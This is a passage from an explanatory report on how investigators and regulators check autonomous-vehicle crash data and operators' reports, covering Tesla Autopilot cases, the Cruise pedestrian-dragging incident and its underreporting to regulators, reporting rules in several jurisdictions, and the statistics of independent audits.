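Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla argues that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted in Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*).

The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs defended the verdict there in September 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate it (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

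The plaintiffs' method of getting the data may no longer work. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today. Stricter controls make it harder for a thief or a guilty driver to alter a log, but they also block investigators who don't have the manufacturer's help.

### The house in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove off the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police he had the self-driving software on. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he also said he had passed out, and his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough".

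Four days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote in a post that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes that the company's data showed the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. He said the car had reached 73 mph and the pedal was still down after the crash.

The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 15 July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). It agreed with Tesla that the driver pressed the accelerator to 100%, and it put the speed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Both figures come from "electronic data recovered from the vehicle". The NTSB used security-camera footage to trace the car's path, which ran straight through a junction where traffic has to turn right.

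Covering Katy, a local news site, wrote that the findings "independently corroborate" Tesla's statement. The NTSB has no stake in Tesla's reputation, so the findings are independent in that respect. But Tesla is a party to the investigation, and the NTSB doesn't name the recorder or say who decoded it. Its staff may have read the EDR with a commercial tool or relied on Tesla to interpret a larger log.

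Even if the NTSB did all the work itself, its pedal figure presumably comes from the same sensors as Tesla's. If a fault made the car record a full press, that reading would appear in both accounts. To rule that out, investigators would have to examine the pedal and its sensors and check that nothing had jammed the pedal.

The pedal reading also doesn't show whether the driver was conscious or what was steering. An unconscious driver's foot can hold a pedal down, so the reading doesn't by itself contradict his account of passing out. Transport Topics (2026) paraphrased Elluswamy as saying that the system wasn't engaged, but the NTSB found that the driver had engaged it and then overridden it. According to Tesla, pressing the accelerator in the Key Largo car stopped the cruise control from braking, but Autopilot could stay on. The steering log from Katy would show whether the software was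 still steering to follow the road.

Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published its findings. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Testing a log against the scene

Investigators reconstructed crashes long before cars kept logs, and the same methods can now test what a log contains. If a car skids to a stop over a distance s on a road with friction coefficient μ, its speed at the start was

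v = √(2μgs)

A 30-metre skid to a stop with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.7 gives an initial speed of √(2 × 0.7 × 9.81 × 30) ≈ 20.3 m/s, or 45 mph. If the car was still moving at 10 m/s when it hit something, the initial speed was √(10² + 412) ≈ 22.6 m/s, or 51 mph. Anti-lock brakes leave fainter marks, so this calculation is often impossible for modern cars. Marks can still be useful when they can't be used to calculate a speed, because braking, spinning wheels and sideways sliding leave different patterns. The NTSB published a photograph of markings on the driveway in Katy. Such markings might show whether the car was braking.

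Engineers can also check the EDR against the damage to the car. They estimate how much energy it took to crush the structure, calculate the change in speed from that, and compare it with the change the EDR recorded. The estimate is rough, but it doesn't depend on the wheel sensors.

Phone records are kept by a different party from the vehicle's logs and use a separate clock. In Tempe, they showed that the safety driver was streaming a show. They are less useful for a driver like McGee, because a call record can't show that someone is searching the floor for a phone.

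Investigators can test a similar car to check a claim about what the software could have done. In April 2021, a Tesla Model S crashed near Spring, Texas, and an early claim was that nobody had been in the driver's seat. NTSB (2021) tested another Model S at the site and found that adaptive cruise control would engage there but automatic steering would not. Autopilot needs both, so it was unavailable on that stretch.

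Fire had damaged the EDR. *Tesla crash texas driver seat occupied ntsb* (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2021) reports that the NTSB's laboratory repaired it with help from the module's manufacturer. The data showed that both front seats were occupied and both belts were buckled. According to Teslarati, the accelerator had reached 98.8%, and the highest speed in the last five seconds was 67 mph. For the Spring crash, unlike the one in Katy, it is clear which recorder the NTSB used and who recovered the data.

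Video from a neighbour's camera can test a logged speed without using any data from the car. Suppose a doorbell camera in a street like the one in Katy films a car passing two driveway edges. An investigator measures the distance between the edges as 25 metres. She counts 23 frames between the moments when the front wheel reaches each one, and the camera records 30 frames a second:

- time = 23 / 30 ≈ 0.767 seconds
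- speed = 25 / 0.767 ≈ 32.6 m/s, or 73 mph.

Her count could be off by one frame and her distance by 25 centimetres. Twenty-four frames over 24.75 metres gives 69 mph, and 22 frames over 25.25 metres gives 77 mph. That range would support a logged speed of 73 mph and rule out 55 mph. To distinguish 73 from 75, she would need points farther apart.

The frame rate matters more than either of those errors. Many security cameras drop frames or vary their rate. If this one had really recorded 25 frames a second, the same count would give only 61 mph, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the log was false. She can check the frame rate by filming a running stopwatch with the same camera and settings. She also has to track the point where the wheel touches the road, because a point higher on the car appears to line up with a different place on the ground.

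Perception is harder to check in this way, but a crash scene can help when the object was stationary. In Key Largo, an investigator who knew where the parked vehicle was before the impact could measure back along the car's path to check the logged 170 feet. To judge whether the car should have detected the vehicle sooner, the investigator would also need to know how visible it was to the car's sensors in the dark. Returning to the site at the same hour with the same model of car and the same software version could help show this.

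## What operators tell regulators and who checks it

On the night of 2 October 2023, the software in a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco misjudged where the car had hit a pedestrian, and the car then dragged her along the road. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. The fullest account is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

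### A frontal impact taken for a side impact

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman crossed 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact carried her onto the Nissan's hood and roof and then threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph about 0.8 seconds after she landed, and the Nissan's driver fled.

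The Cruise software tracked and classified the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. Its tracking became intermittent within a second of that collision. The car began to brake and steer only 0.25 seconds before it hit her, when it detected something in the space ahead, and this slowed it by about 0.5 mph. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

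What happened next was avoidable. Cruise's collision detector first used sensor data to detect that the car had hit something, then used the most recent object tracks to locate the impact. Just before impact, the lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The track didn't match her real position, so the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over in the outermost lane.

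The car was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging the woman about 20 feet. A wide-angle camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

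The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and the software mistook this for a malfunction that required an immediate stop. In notes on the investigation, Luu adds that one wheel was spinning on the woman's leg, that the car took this for a failed wheel-speed sensor, and that it could otherwise have driven up to 100 feet to pull over.

Other onboard data also conflicted with a simple side impact. The anti-lock brakes activated 0.23 seconds after the impact, when the left front wheel ran over the woman, and the traction control activated later as her body resisted the car's movement. A runtime monitor that compared these signals with the collision report might have kept the car stationary. It would only have needed to detect that the car was not moving freely, without recognizing a pedestrian.

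Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Its analysis was only partly independent. Its engineers inspected the car and went through the recordings frame by frame, but they used Cruise's own viewing tool and relied on Cruise's data, saying they could not guarantee its accuracy or completeness. The causes they identified also matched those in Cruise's internal analysis.

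A contractor's estimate from the scene roughly matches the log. The contractor, who photographed it that night, saw blood two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped. If the car braked evenly from 18.6 mph over the 1.78 seconds before its first stop, it covered about 24 feet. Adding the 20 feet of dragging gives 44 feet, or a little over three lengths of a small hatchback.

### The briefings

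The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's executives concentrated on correcting this, and the company showed journalists a clip that ended just before its own car hit the woman. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff who prepared the first press statement did not yet know about the dragging.

At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matthew Wood, posted internally that the car had driven on after the collision. A 45-second, nine-camera video of the dragging had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but no employee was notified of it until 6:28. More than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the day's briefings with officials began. Senior leaders discussed whether to correct the press statement or show journalists the full video, and decided to do neither.

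Cruise planned to show officials the full video and let it "speak for itself". Its staff would answer questions about the dragging if anyone asked.

| Audience on 3 October | What happened to the video | Did the dragging come up? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's transport adviser, 10:05 a.m. | Connection problems | No |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Froze or went black; Wood paused it at the impact and did not resume | No |
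| California DMV and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | No |
| City transport, police and fire agencies, 3:30 p.m. | Played several times without trouble | Yes, officials asked about it |

The last meeting suggests that the plan could work when the video played properly. But even with a perfect connection, relying on officials to notice a detail in one of nine small pictures is a poor way to report a serious injury. The CPUC had only a phone call that day, and Cruise's employees say the agency declined an offer to see the video.

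The DMV says the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop, and one of the Cruise employees present agrees. Others remember the full video playing at least once. A forensic examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks Wood probably played the full version but that the connection may well have hidden the dragging. Its investigators also heard second-hand that an employee had said "we dodged a bullet" afterwards.

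On 10 October, the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras, starting 60 seconds before the collision. Three days later, Cruise showed the DMV a nine-minute compilation from six cameras that left out the low front views, which showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. An official asked where the nine-camera version was, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day. By then, Forbes had reported the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

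### Two written reports

NHTSA's rules at the time required a report within one day of a serious crash and an update at ten days. The form required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise assigned the first draft to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging. The lawyer who approved the draft did know, because she had discussed the dragging in the meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing. The finished report described the Nissan's collision and the Cruise car's impact but omitted the dragging.

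For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, "in particular" on the pedestrian's condition. One replied that there was no news, referring only to her condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there were no updates of any kind and refiled the original description with a statement that nothing had changed. Cruise's procedures did not require anyone to review a report if the paralegal decided that it needed no update.

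Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November, after pressure from its majority owner, General Motors. Even then, one of Cruise's lawyers argued that doing so was unnecessary because a recall report would soon cover the dragging.

Cruise's own video was enough for NHTSA to detect what the report's writers had left out. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour before filing the first report, and on 13 October an NHTSA official told Cruise that the footage showed the car starting up again.

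### Intent and penalties

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to government. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It did not interview the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors.

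In the criminal case, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The charge concerned the written report, while Quinn Emanuel's finding rested largely on Cruise's attempts to show the video, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. A company also has reasons to accept a charge in a deal that avoids a trial. Neither document shows what any particular employee intended.

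The official penalties were small for a company of this size:

- The CPUC imposed $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum available to it. This was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld the full account. Cruise had first proposed $75,000, and a CPUC ruling told it to explain why it should not pay more.
- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024.
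- The criminal fine was $500,000, as part of an agreement that defers prosecution for three years if Cruise meets its terms.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). Losing the permit was probably a much stronger sanction. Cruise stopped driving nationwide, its chief executive and several senior managers left, and the company later closed its robotaxi business.

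The CPUC also rejected calls for an independent investigation, so the public record of what the car did still comes mainly from Cruise's data, as interpreted by a firm Cruise hired.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed more than a fine. After Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports, it added missing details about the automated driving system's role to four of them, all on low-speed crashes without severe injury. For at least two years, Cruise also had to report every 90 days how many miles its cars had driven in each zip code, what software updates it had made, and which traffic violations it knew of, including any that had not led to a citation. NHTSA does not routinely require these 90-day reports from operators that have not been caught leaving something out.

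Even so, NHTSA continued to rely on Cruise's own sorting of its records. When NHTSA closed its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it cited 1,113 reports in which Cruise had identified a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these involved a collision with a pedestrian, and three of the collisions caused injury. Collisions are fairly easy to define, but Cruise had to judge which close passes counted as conflicts.

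### The Standing General Order today

Cruise filed its reports under an earlier version of the Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced that version on 16 June 2025 and lasts three years from the date it was issued in April 2025. It binds only the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has formally served with it.

A company must consider reporting a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. This means a company can't avoid a report on the grounds that the system handed over control a moment before impact. The definition of a crash also includes collisions between others that the automated car allegedly contributed to without touching anything, for example by braking suddenly.

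The deadline depends on the outcome:

- Five days after the company learns of the crash, if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, any vehicle in the crash struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing.
- The 15th of the following month for less serious crashes, if the property damage will probably exceed $1,000. Below that amount, a report is due only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

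A company that learns on 1 October of a crash that put someone in hospital must report it by 6 October, but has until 15 November if the crash only dented a car. The duty to report starts when the company has "notice" of the crash, which includes news reports and customers' complaints, so it can't wait until it has verified the facts.

The deadline is now five days instead of one, and companies no longer have to file scheduled updates when they have no new information. A company must file an update by the 15th of the next month if it learns something materially different about certain items, including the severity of injuries, the car's movement before the crash and the narrative. Under these rules, Cruise's paralegal would have had more time to learn about the dragging, but the company would not have had to file the ten-day update, which at least required someone to look at the report again.

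The maximum penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, a single violation lasting the 31 days until Cruise submitted its corrected report would cost about $864,000.

Most of the form is public. Companies can claim confidentiality for three items: the name of the software version, whether the car was operating within its approved conditions, and the narrative, which is the one item that can explain how the crash happened. NHTSA still receives all three, so the redactions mainly limit checks by researchers, journalists and other road users.

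The order does not require operators to report mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects that was not designed to support normalized comparisons. Without mileage, a large fleet with a low crash rate can look more dangerous than a small fleet with a high one. Some operators publish their mileage, but the order provides no way to check those figures.

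The order also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone triggers no report, which helps explain why NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media. Some commenters in 2026 wanted the order to cover more. NHTSA replied that reports of near misses would add to the burden on industry, which it puts at about 19,200 hours a year under the current order. The agency is planning a formal rule to make the order permanent, so the scope could still change.

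NHTSA can investigate suspicious-looking filings, and it also uses complaints and media reports. But it may never learn of a crash that a company doesn't report. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but said the new version did not meaningfully address underreporting.

### Tesla's robotaxi filings

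Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025. It claimed confidentiality for the narratives in its crash reports to NHTSA, so the public could read the date, place and severity of each crash, but not what the car had done. Waymo leaves its narratives public, which makes it harder to argue that a short account of a collision must reveal trade secrets.

Without the narrative, a reader cannot distinguish a robotaxi that drove into a parked car from one that was rear-ended at a red light, because both appear as a collision with a passenger car. Some entries on the form, such as the vehicles' movements before the crash, give clues but don't explain why the robotaxi moved as it did.

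The entries that stay public can also be wrong. Tesla first listed a July 2025 crash as causing only property damage, then later changed the entry to an injury with hospitalisation. A company may learn of an injury days after a crash, so the change does not prove that the first report was careless or dishonest. The severity of a crash also affects the reporting deadline. A crash that sends someone to hospital must be reported within five days, while one that causes only property damage can be reported the next month. Anyone who downloaded the data before the change would have counted one injury too few.

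The narratives became public in 2026 and showed that a remote driver had been at the controls in two of the crashes, which goes beyond remote assistance. The order still covers such crashes if the automated driving system was engaged in the previous 30 seconds. That is sensible, because the system's difficulties may be why the human took over. But before then, outsiders had no good way to tell that these two crashes raised questions about the video link, the delay in the controls or the remote driver's judgement, as well as about the software.

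The narratives are now public, but they are still Tesla's own account. To check who was steering, an investigator would need the log of the remote driver's commands and the times the car received them.

### Rules in other jurisdictions

California has two regulators for robotaxis. The DMV issues permits to test and deploy automated vehicles, and the CPUC regulates passenger services. At the time of the Cruise crash, the DMV's collision form, which includes a narrative, applied to cars under a testing permit. Cruise concluded that it did not have to file one because its car was operating under a deployment permit. A company that had moved from testing to commercial service therefore had to give the DMV a less detailed account of its worst crash than a company still testing would have.

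California has since added police observations as a source of information independent of the company and the car's sensors. Under a 2024 state law, AB 1777, officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able since July 2026 to issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notices cover only what officers happen to see and would miss most of what the cameras on Austin's buses recorded.

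The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on investigators and criminal law. A company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant information, and the penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame, much as the NTSB does. The government must monitor how automated vehicles perform and publish its findings. It plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how often the inspectors will go beyond a company's logs.

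In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of automated vehicle before it goes on sale. Under a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the authority or a technical service it appoints audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the vehicle, so officials have their own measurements before approval. Once the vehicles are in use, the authority depends largely on the manufacturer's reports of safety-related occurrences.

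China's national rules for road testing, issued in 2021, require cars to transmit some data while they drive, including their position, their speed and whether the automated driving system is in control. This makes it much harder for a company to change its account of the car's speed afterwards, though it can't show that the original reading was right. The car must also store more detailed data, including what it perceived and video of its surroundings, covering at least the 90 seconds before a crash. The company has 24 hours to report a crash that causes death or serious injury.

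The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 resemble the EU's approach, with audits, tests and reports on vehicles in use. They come in two forms, a regulation and a global technical regulation. Countries that use type approval can apply the first, which an authority enforces before sale. Countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, would first have to write the second into national law. The amount of outside checking will therefore depend on each country.

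| Jurisdiction | What operators report | Who can examine detailed data | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Crashes covered by the Standing General Order | NHTSA on request; NTSB in its own investigations | Complaints, media reports and investigations; no routine comparison |
| California | Crashes during testing; operating data for passenger services | DMV and CPUC on request | Police notices of traffic violations |
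| United Kingdom (2024 Act) | Information the regulator requires | Regulator and incident inspectors | Inspectors can gather their own |
| European Union | Safety-related occurrences in use | Approval authority | Tests before approval |
| China (2021 testing rules) | Serious crashes within 24 hours, plus live data | Local authorities | Live copy limits later editing but comes from the car |
| United Nations rules | Critical and significant occurrences | National authority | Tests and audits, as each country applies them |

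All of these systems let some authority obtain more than the company's summary, and that access would have been enough to expose Cruise's omission. Few of them regularly compare companies' reports with evidence from outside the car. Authorities usually look for such evidence after a crash or a complaint, so they are likely to find errors in reports that already look suspicious but miss them in reports that look routine.

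### Testing safety claims with insurance and police data

Operators also tell regulators and the public how safe their fleets are overall. Researchers have checked some of these statements against insurance claims and police records, which other people create for their own purposes.

Di Lillo, Gode, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re collaborated on the study. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over about 200 billion miles. In 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. At the human rate, the same mileage would have produced 78 and 26, so Waymo's totals were 88% and 92% lower.

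With only two injury claims, the fleet's true average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2. Even 7.2 is 72% below the 26 expected for human drivers, so the evidence still points to fewer injury claims than human drivers would have, but the 92% figure is imprecise. Both injury claims were also still open, and people may file more claims long after a crash.

Insurance data has an important advantage over crash reports because the injured person files the claim, and the operator can't prevent that by omitting details from a form. But liability claims against an operator mostly reflect crashes that someone blames on its vehicle. If a robotaxi brakes sharply for no good reason and the car behind hits it, the claim will probably go to the rear driver's insurer.

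The mileage came from Waymo. If Waymo had overstated it by 10%, the expected number of injury claims would fall from 26 to about 23.6, and the reduction would still be 92% after rounding. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if the company had driven a thirteenth of the distance it stated. An unverified figure is tolerable when no believable error in it would change the conclusion. For a fleet reported to be 10% safer than human drivers, the same 10% error would remove almost the whole advantage.

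In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, took the company's crashes from its reports under the Standing General Order. They based the human rates on police-reported crashes and estimates of traffic in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

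A robotaxi company must report even fairly minor crashes, while human drivers often don't call the police. Blincoe and colleagues at NHTSA estimated in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* that police reports miss about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of those that only damage property. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the police count by the share of crashes that police record. If police data gives humans 2.7 injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 0.8, the uncorrected reduction is 70%. The correction raises the human rate to 2.7 / 0.68 ≈ 4.0 and the reduction to 80%.

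The correction is reasonable, but it makes the operator look better and rests on a national estimate that may not fit San Francisco or Phoenix. Comparisons based on deployed airbags or serious injuries need less correction, because people usually report such crashes. These crashes are also harder for an operator to misclassify. But they are rare, so a small fleet may need years to drive enough miles for a clear result.

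This comparison relies on Waymo for the mileage, as the insurance study does, and also for the list of Waymo's crashes. Researchers could check that list against police reports. If a city's police had recorded 50 Waymo crashes that met the reporting criteria, and 45 of them appeared in the company's filings, Waymo would have reported 90% of them. The share might be lower for crashes without a police report, since Waymo would know that nobody else had a record of them.

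Academics with no ties to an operator have less data. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They matched crashes that happened in similar circumstances and looked for conditions that were more common in one group. They report that vehicles with automated driving systems were generally less likely to crash in similar situations, but were 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning.

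Those ratios help show where to test, but they are weaker evidence of how often the vehicles crash. The researchers had records of crashes but not of trips that ended safely. If robotaxis did an unusually large share of their driving at dusk, they would also have an unusually large share of their crashes then, even if dusk were no more dangerous for them than noon. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need each fleet's mileage by time of day and type of manoeuvre, which the operators hold.

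## When an independent check is worth its cost

A law could require every report to be checked against outside evidence, or only some reports, or none. The choice depends partly on who gains from a favourable report and partly on how often reports are false, because when false reports are rare, even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms.

### Incentives and blind spots

Koopman argues in *Independence and Safety* that safety does not happen without independent oversight. He imagines an assessor who works for a robotaxi company's head of engineering. The head of engineering gets a huge bonus if the launch is on time, and will fire an assessor who withholds approval. Good intentions don't solve this, because everyone up to the chief executive is under similar pressure.

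ISO 26262, a car industry safety standard, grades independence by how separate the reviewer is from whoever did the work, ranging from a different person to someone in another department. Koopman thinks this assumes too much about how companies behave. He counts a review as independent only if the reviewers are competent and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular result. That rules out an assessor whose stock options lose their value if the launch is delayed, and a consultant who helps a company prepare for an assessment and then carries it out.

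Koopman's argument is about who approves a release, and he treats the choice between internal and external reviewers as a separate question. His argument doesn't show that a city needs roadside lidars. The case for outside sensors rests more on shared blind spots, which even an honest reviewer can't find from the vehicle's logs alone.

Recent cases support both arguments. Cruise had video of its car dragging a pedestrian but left the dragging out of its written reports. Cameras controlled by the school district in Austin revealed Waymo's school-bus violations there.

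Koopman also wants a vehicle's release to depend on the result. If a company can't release a vehicle without a positive assessment, the pressure to meet a release date becomes pressure to pass. That is an improvement if only a safe vehicle can pass, but the requirement also rewards a company for tuning its vehicle to the assessment, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

### Objections to a general duty

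An automated vehicle often has better data than any outside sensor because it carries several kinds of sensor and stays close to the road users that matter to it. A roadside sensor can be much less accurate, as the tests in Michigan and New York showed. Requiring every report to be checked against such sensors would cast doubt on many correct logs. This is less of a problem for coarse questions, since a camera that can't place a car to within a metre can still show it running a red light.

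Covering a whole city would be expensive. The Arizona site covered 170 metres of road, so a city with 5,000 kilometres of streets would need about 29,000 such sites, and people to clean, align and repair them. NHTSA has objected even to the much smaller burden of near-miss reports.

Jackson and colleagues, who designed Certified Control, object on technical grounds to testing a system without regard to how it is built. Because such testing is independent of the design process, the testers can't use the system's structure to support a safety claim, and they don't concentrate on its weakest points. It is also slow. By Jackson and colleagues' figures, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is lower than human drivers'. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering in late 2025, this would take more than two and a half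 years, and the software would change many times in that period.

Knowing a system's design helps a tester choose what to test, which seems a good reason to let outside testers study the design rather than leave testing to the designers. For example, a tester who knew that Uber's software delayed braking for one second would have tried sudden obstacles first.

Cameras also record people unconnected with the vehicle under test. If 20,000 vehicles a day pass a junction and 100 are robotaxis, a camera there films 199 other vehicles for every robotaxi, along with the pedestrians. A lidar would reveal less about them, but it couldn't show whose car it had recorded. Keeping only the footage around each robotaxi and deleting the rest within days would remove most of the privacy risk. Raw logs from the vehicle need similar limits, since its cameras film the same bystanders.

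Operators also have designs to protect. Object lists, planned paths and software reveal far more than the crash narratives that Tesla at first kept confidential. A regulator could examine this material in confidence and publish only its findings, but the public would then have to trust the regulator. Zero-knowledge proofs could reveal even less, but they would prove only that the recorded values satisfy a rule.

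### Positions in between

Colford (2018), in *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards*, proposed that NHTSA, state regulators and companies agree on scenarios for third parties to test on highways, city streets and residential roads. Companies would not have to share their internal training scenarios, which would protect trade secrets. But the scheme Colford describes is voluntary, and companies with the weakest systems would have the least reason to join. A company could also train its vehicles on the agreed scenarios.

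In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman told a committee of the US Congress that the only viable route to safety was for companies to follow their own industry's standards, which is a more basic measure than sensor checks.

NHTSA and the NTSB mostly check after something has gone wrong. This focuses effort on reports that are more likely to be false and limits the intrusion on bystanders and companies. But someone has to notice the incident first, and in Austin, weeks of violations went unwatched on the district's own recordings.

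Authorities could also sample ordinary driving, or reserve constant checks for claims that would be dangerous if false. Both are cheaper than checking everything.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one report in 10,000 is false, and a check raises an alarm for 95% of false reports and 1% of true ones. In a million reports, the check raises alarms for 95 of the 100 false reports and 9,999 of the 999,900 true ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are for false reports.

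Odds give the same answer more quickly. Before any check, the odds that a report is false are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 95 times as likely for a false report as for a true one, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 95:

- one alarm: 95 / 9,999 ≈ 0.0095, a probability of 0.9%
- two alarms: 95² / 9,999 ≈ 0.90, or 47%
- three alarms: 95³ / 9,999 ≈ 86, or 99%.

An authority that acts only when all three checks raise an alarm will miss more false reports, because three checks that each catch 95% of false reports all catch the same one only 86% of the time (0.95³).

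The improvement also depends on the checks being independent. Suppose a tenth of each check's false alarms come from a cause that sets off every check, such as a shared outdated map. When two checks both raise an alarm, the report is then false only about 8% of the time. The figure is still about 8% when a third check with the same weakness also raises an alarm.

The table shows how often an alarm is real when false reports are more common.

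| Share of reports that are false | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Two alarms, a tenth of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.9% | 99% |

Checking a group of reports in which 1 in 100 is false, rather than 1 in 10,000, makes an alarm more reliable by about as much as adding a second independent check, and it costs less. An authority might find such a group among reports about crashes, unusual weather or newly released software. If one in ten company accounts of serious crashes were wrong, a single outside source that contradicted an account would usually be right.

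The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If the vehicle only saves a minute of raw sensor data, 10,000 false alarms in a million reports use some storage. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the work takes about 840 hours, or nearly nine hours for every false report found. If the vehicle brakes hard each time, the check will probably cause crashes. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic for some checks. The best V2X position check in the Luxembourg simulations rejected 16% of valid messages.

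### Auditing one event in ten

Suppose a fleet commits 20 violations in a month, and an auditor checks each event with a probability of 10%. The chance of missing any one violation is 0.9, so the chance of missing all of them is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

and the auditor has an 88% chance of catching at least one. On average she will catch two. One may be enough, since the cars in a fleet generally run the same software, and a confirmed violation gives her grounds to demand the remaining records.

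Sampling is much less effective for rare events. With five violations, the chance of sampling at least one falls to 41%, and with one violation it is 10%. A random audit could reveal that a fleet habitually passes stopped school buses, but it would probably miss a single case of a car dragging a pedestrian.

Shared errors reduce the number of violations the audit can find. Suppose the auditor's software fails to recognise a bus's flashing lights in the same conditions as the car's software, and this accounts for 15 of the 20 violations. She can then find only the other five, and her chance of finding at least one is 41%, although she checks as many events as before.

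The 88% also holds only if the operator can't predict which events she will check. Suppose she relies on fixed cameras at a tenth of the city's junctions. If the cars commit no violations at those junctions, her chance of catching one falls to zero, however many they commit elsewhere. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because engineers who receive complaints only from junctions with cameras will naturally fix those junctions first.

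Moving the cameras and drawing random minutes of driving from the whole fleet both help. The list of minutes must not depend on the operator's judgement about what counts as an event. Each vehicle could send the auditor a checksum of its log every day, before she draws the minutes, so that she can detect any later changes. She would also need an outside count of the cars on the road, because she can't use a checksum to detect a trip that the operator never logged.

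### Aircraft that check each other's positions

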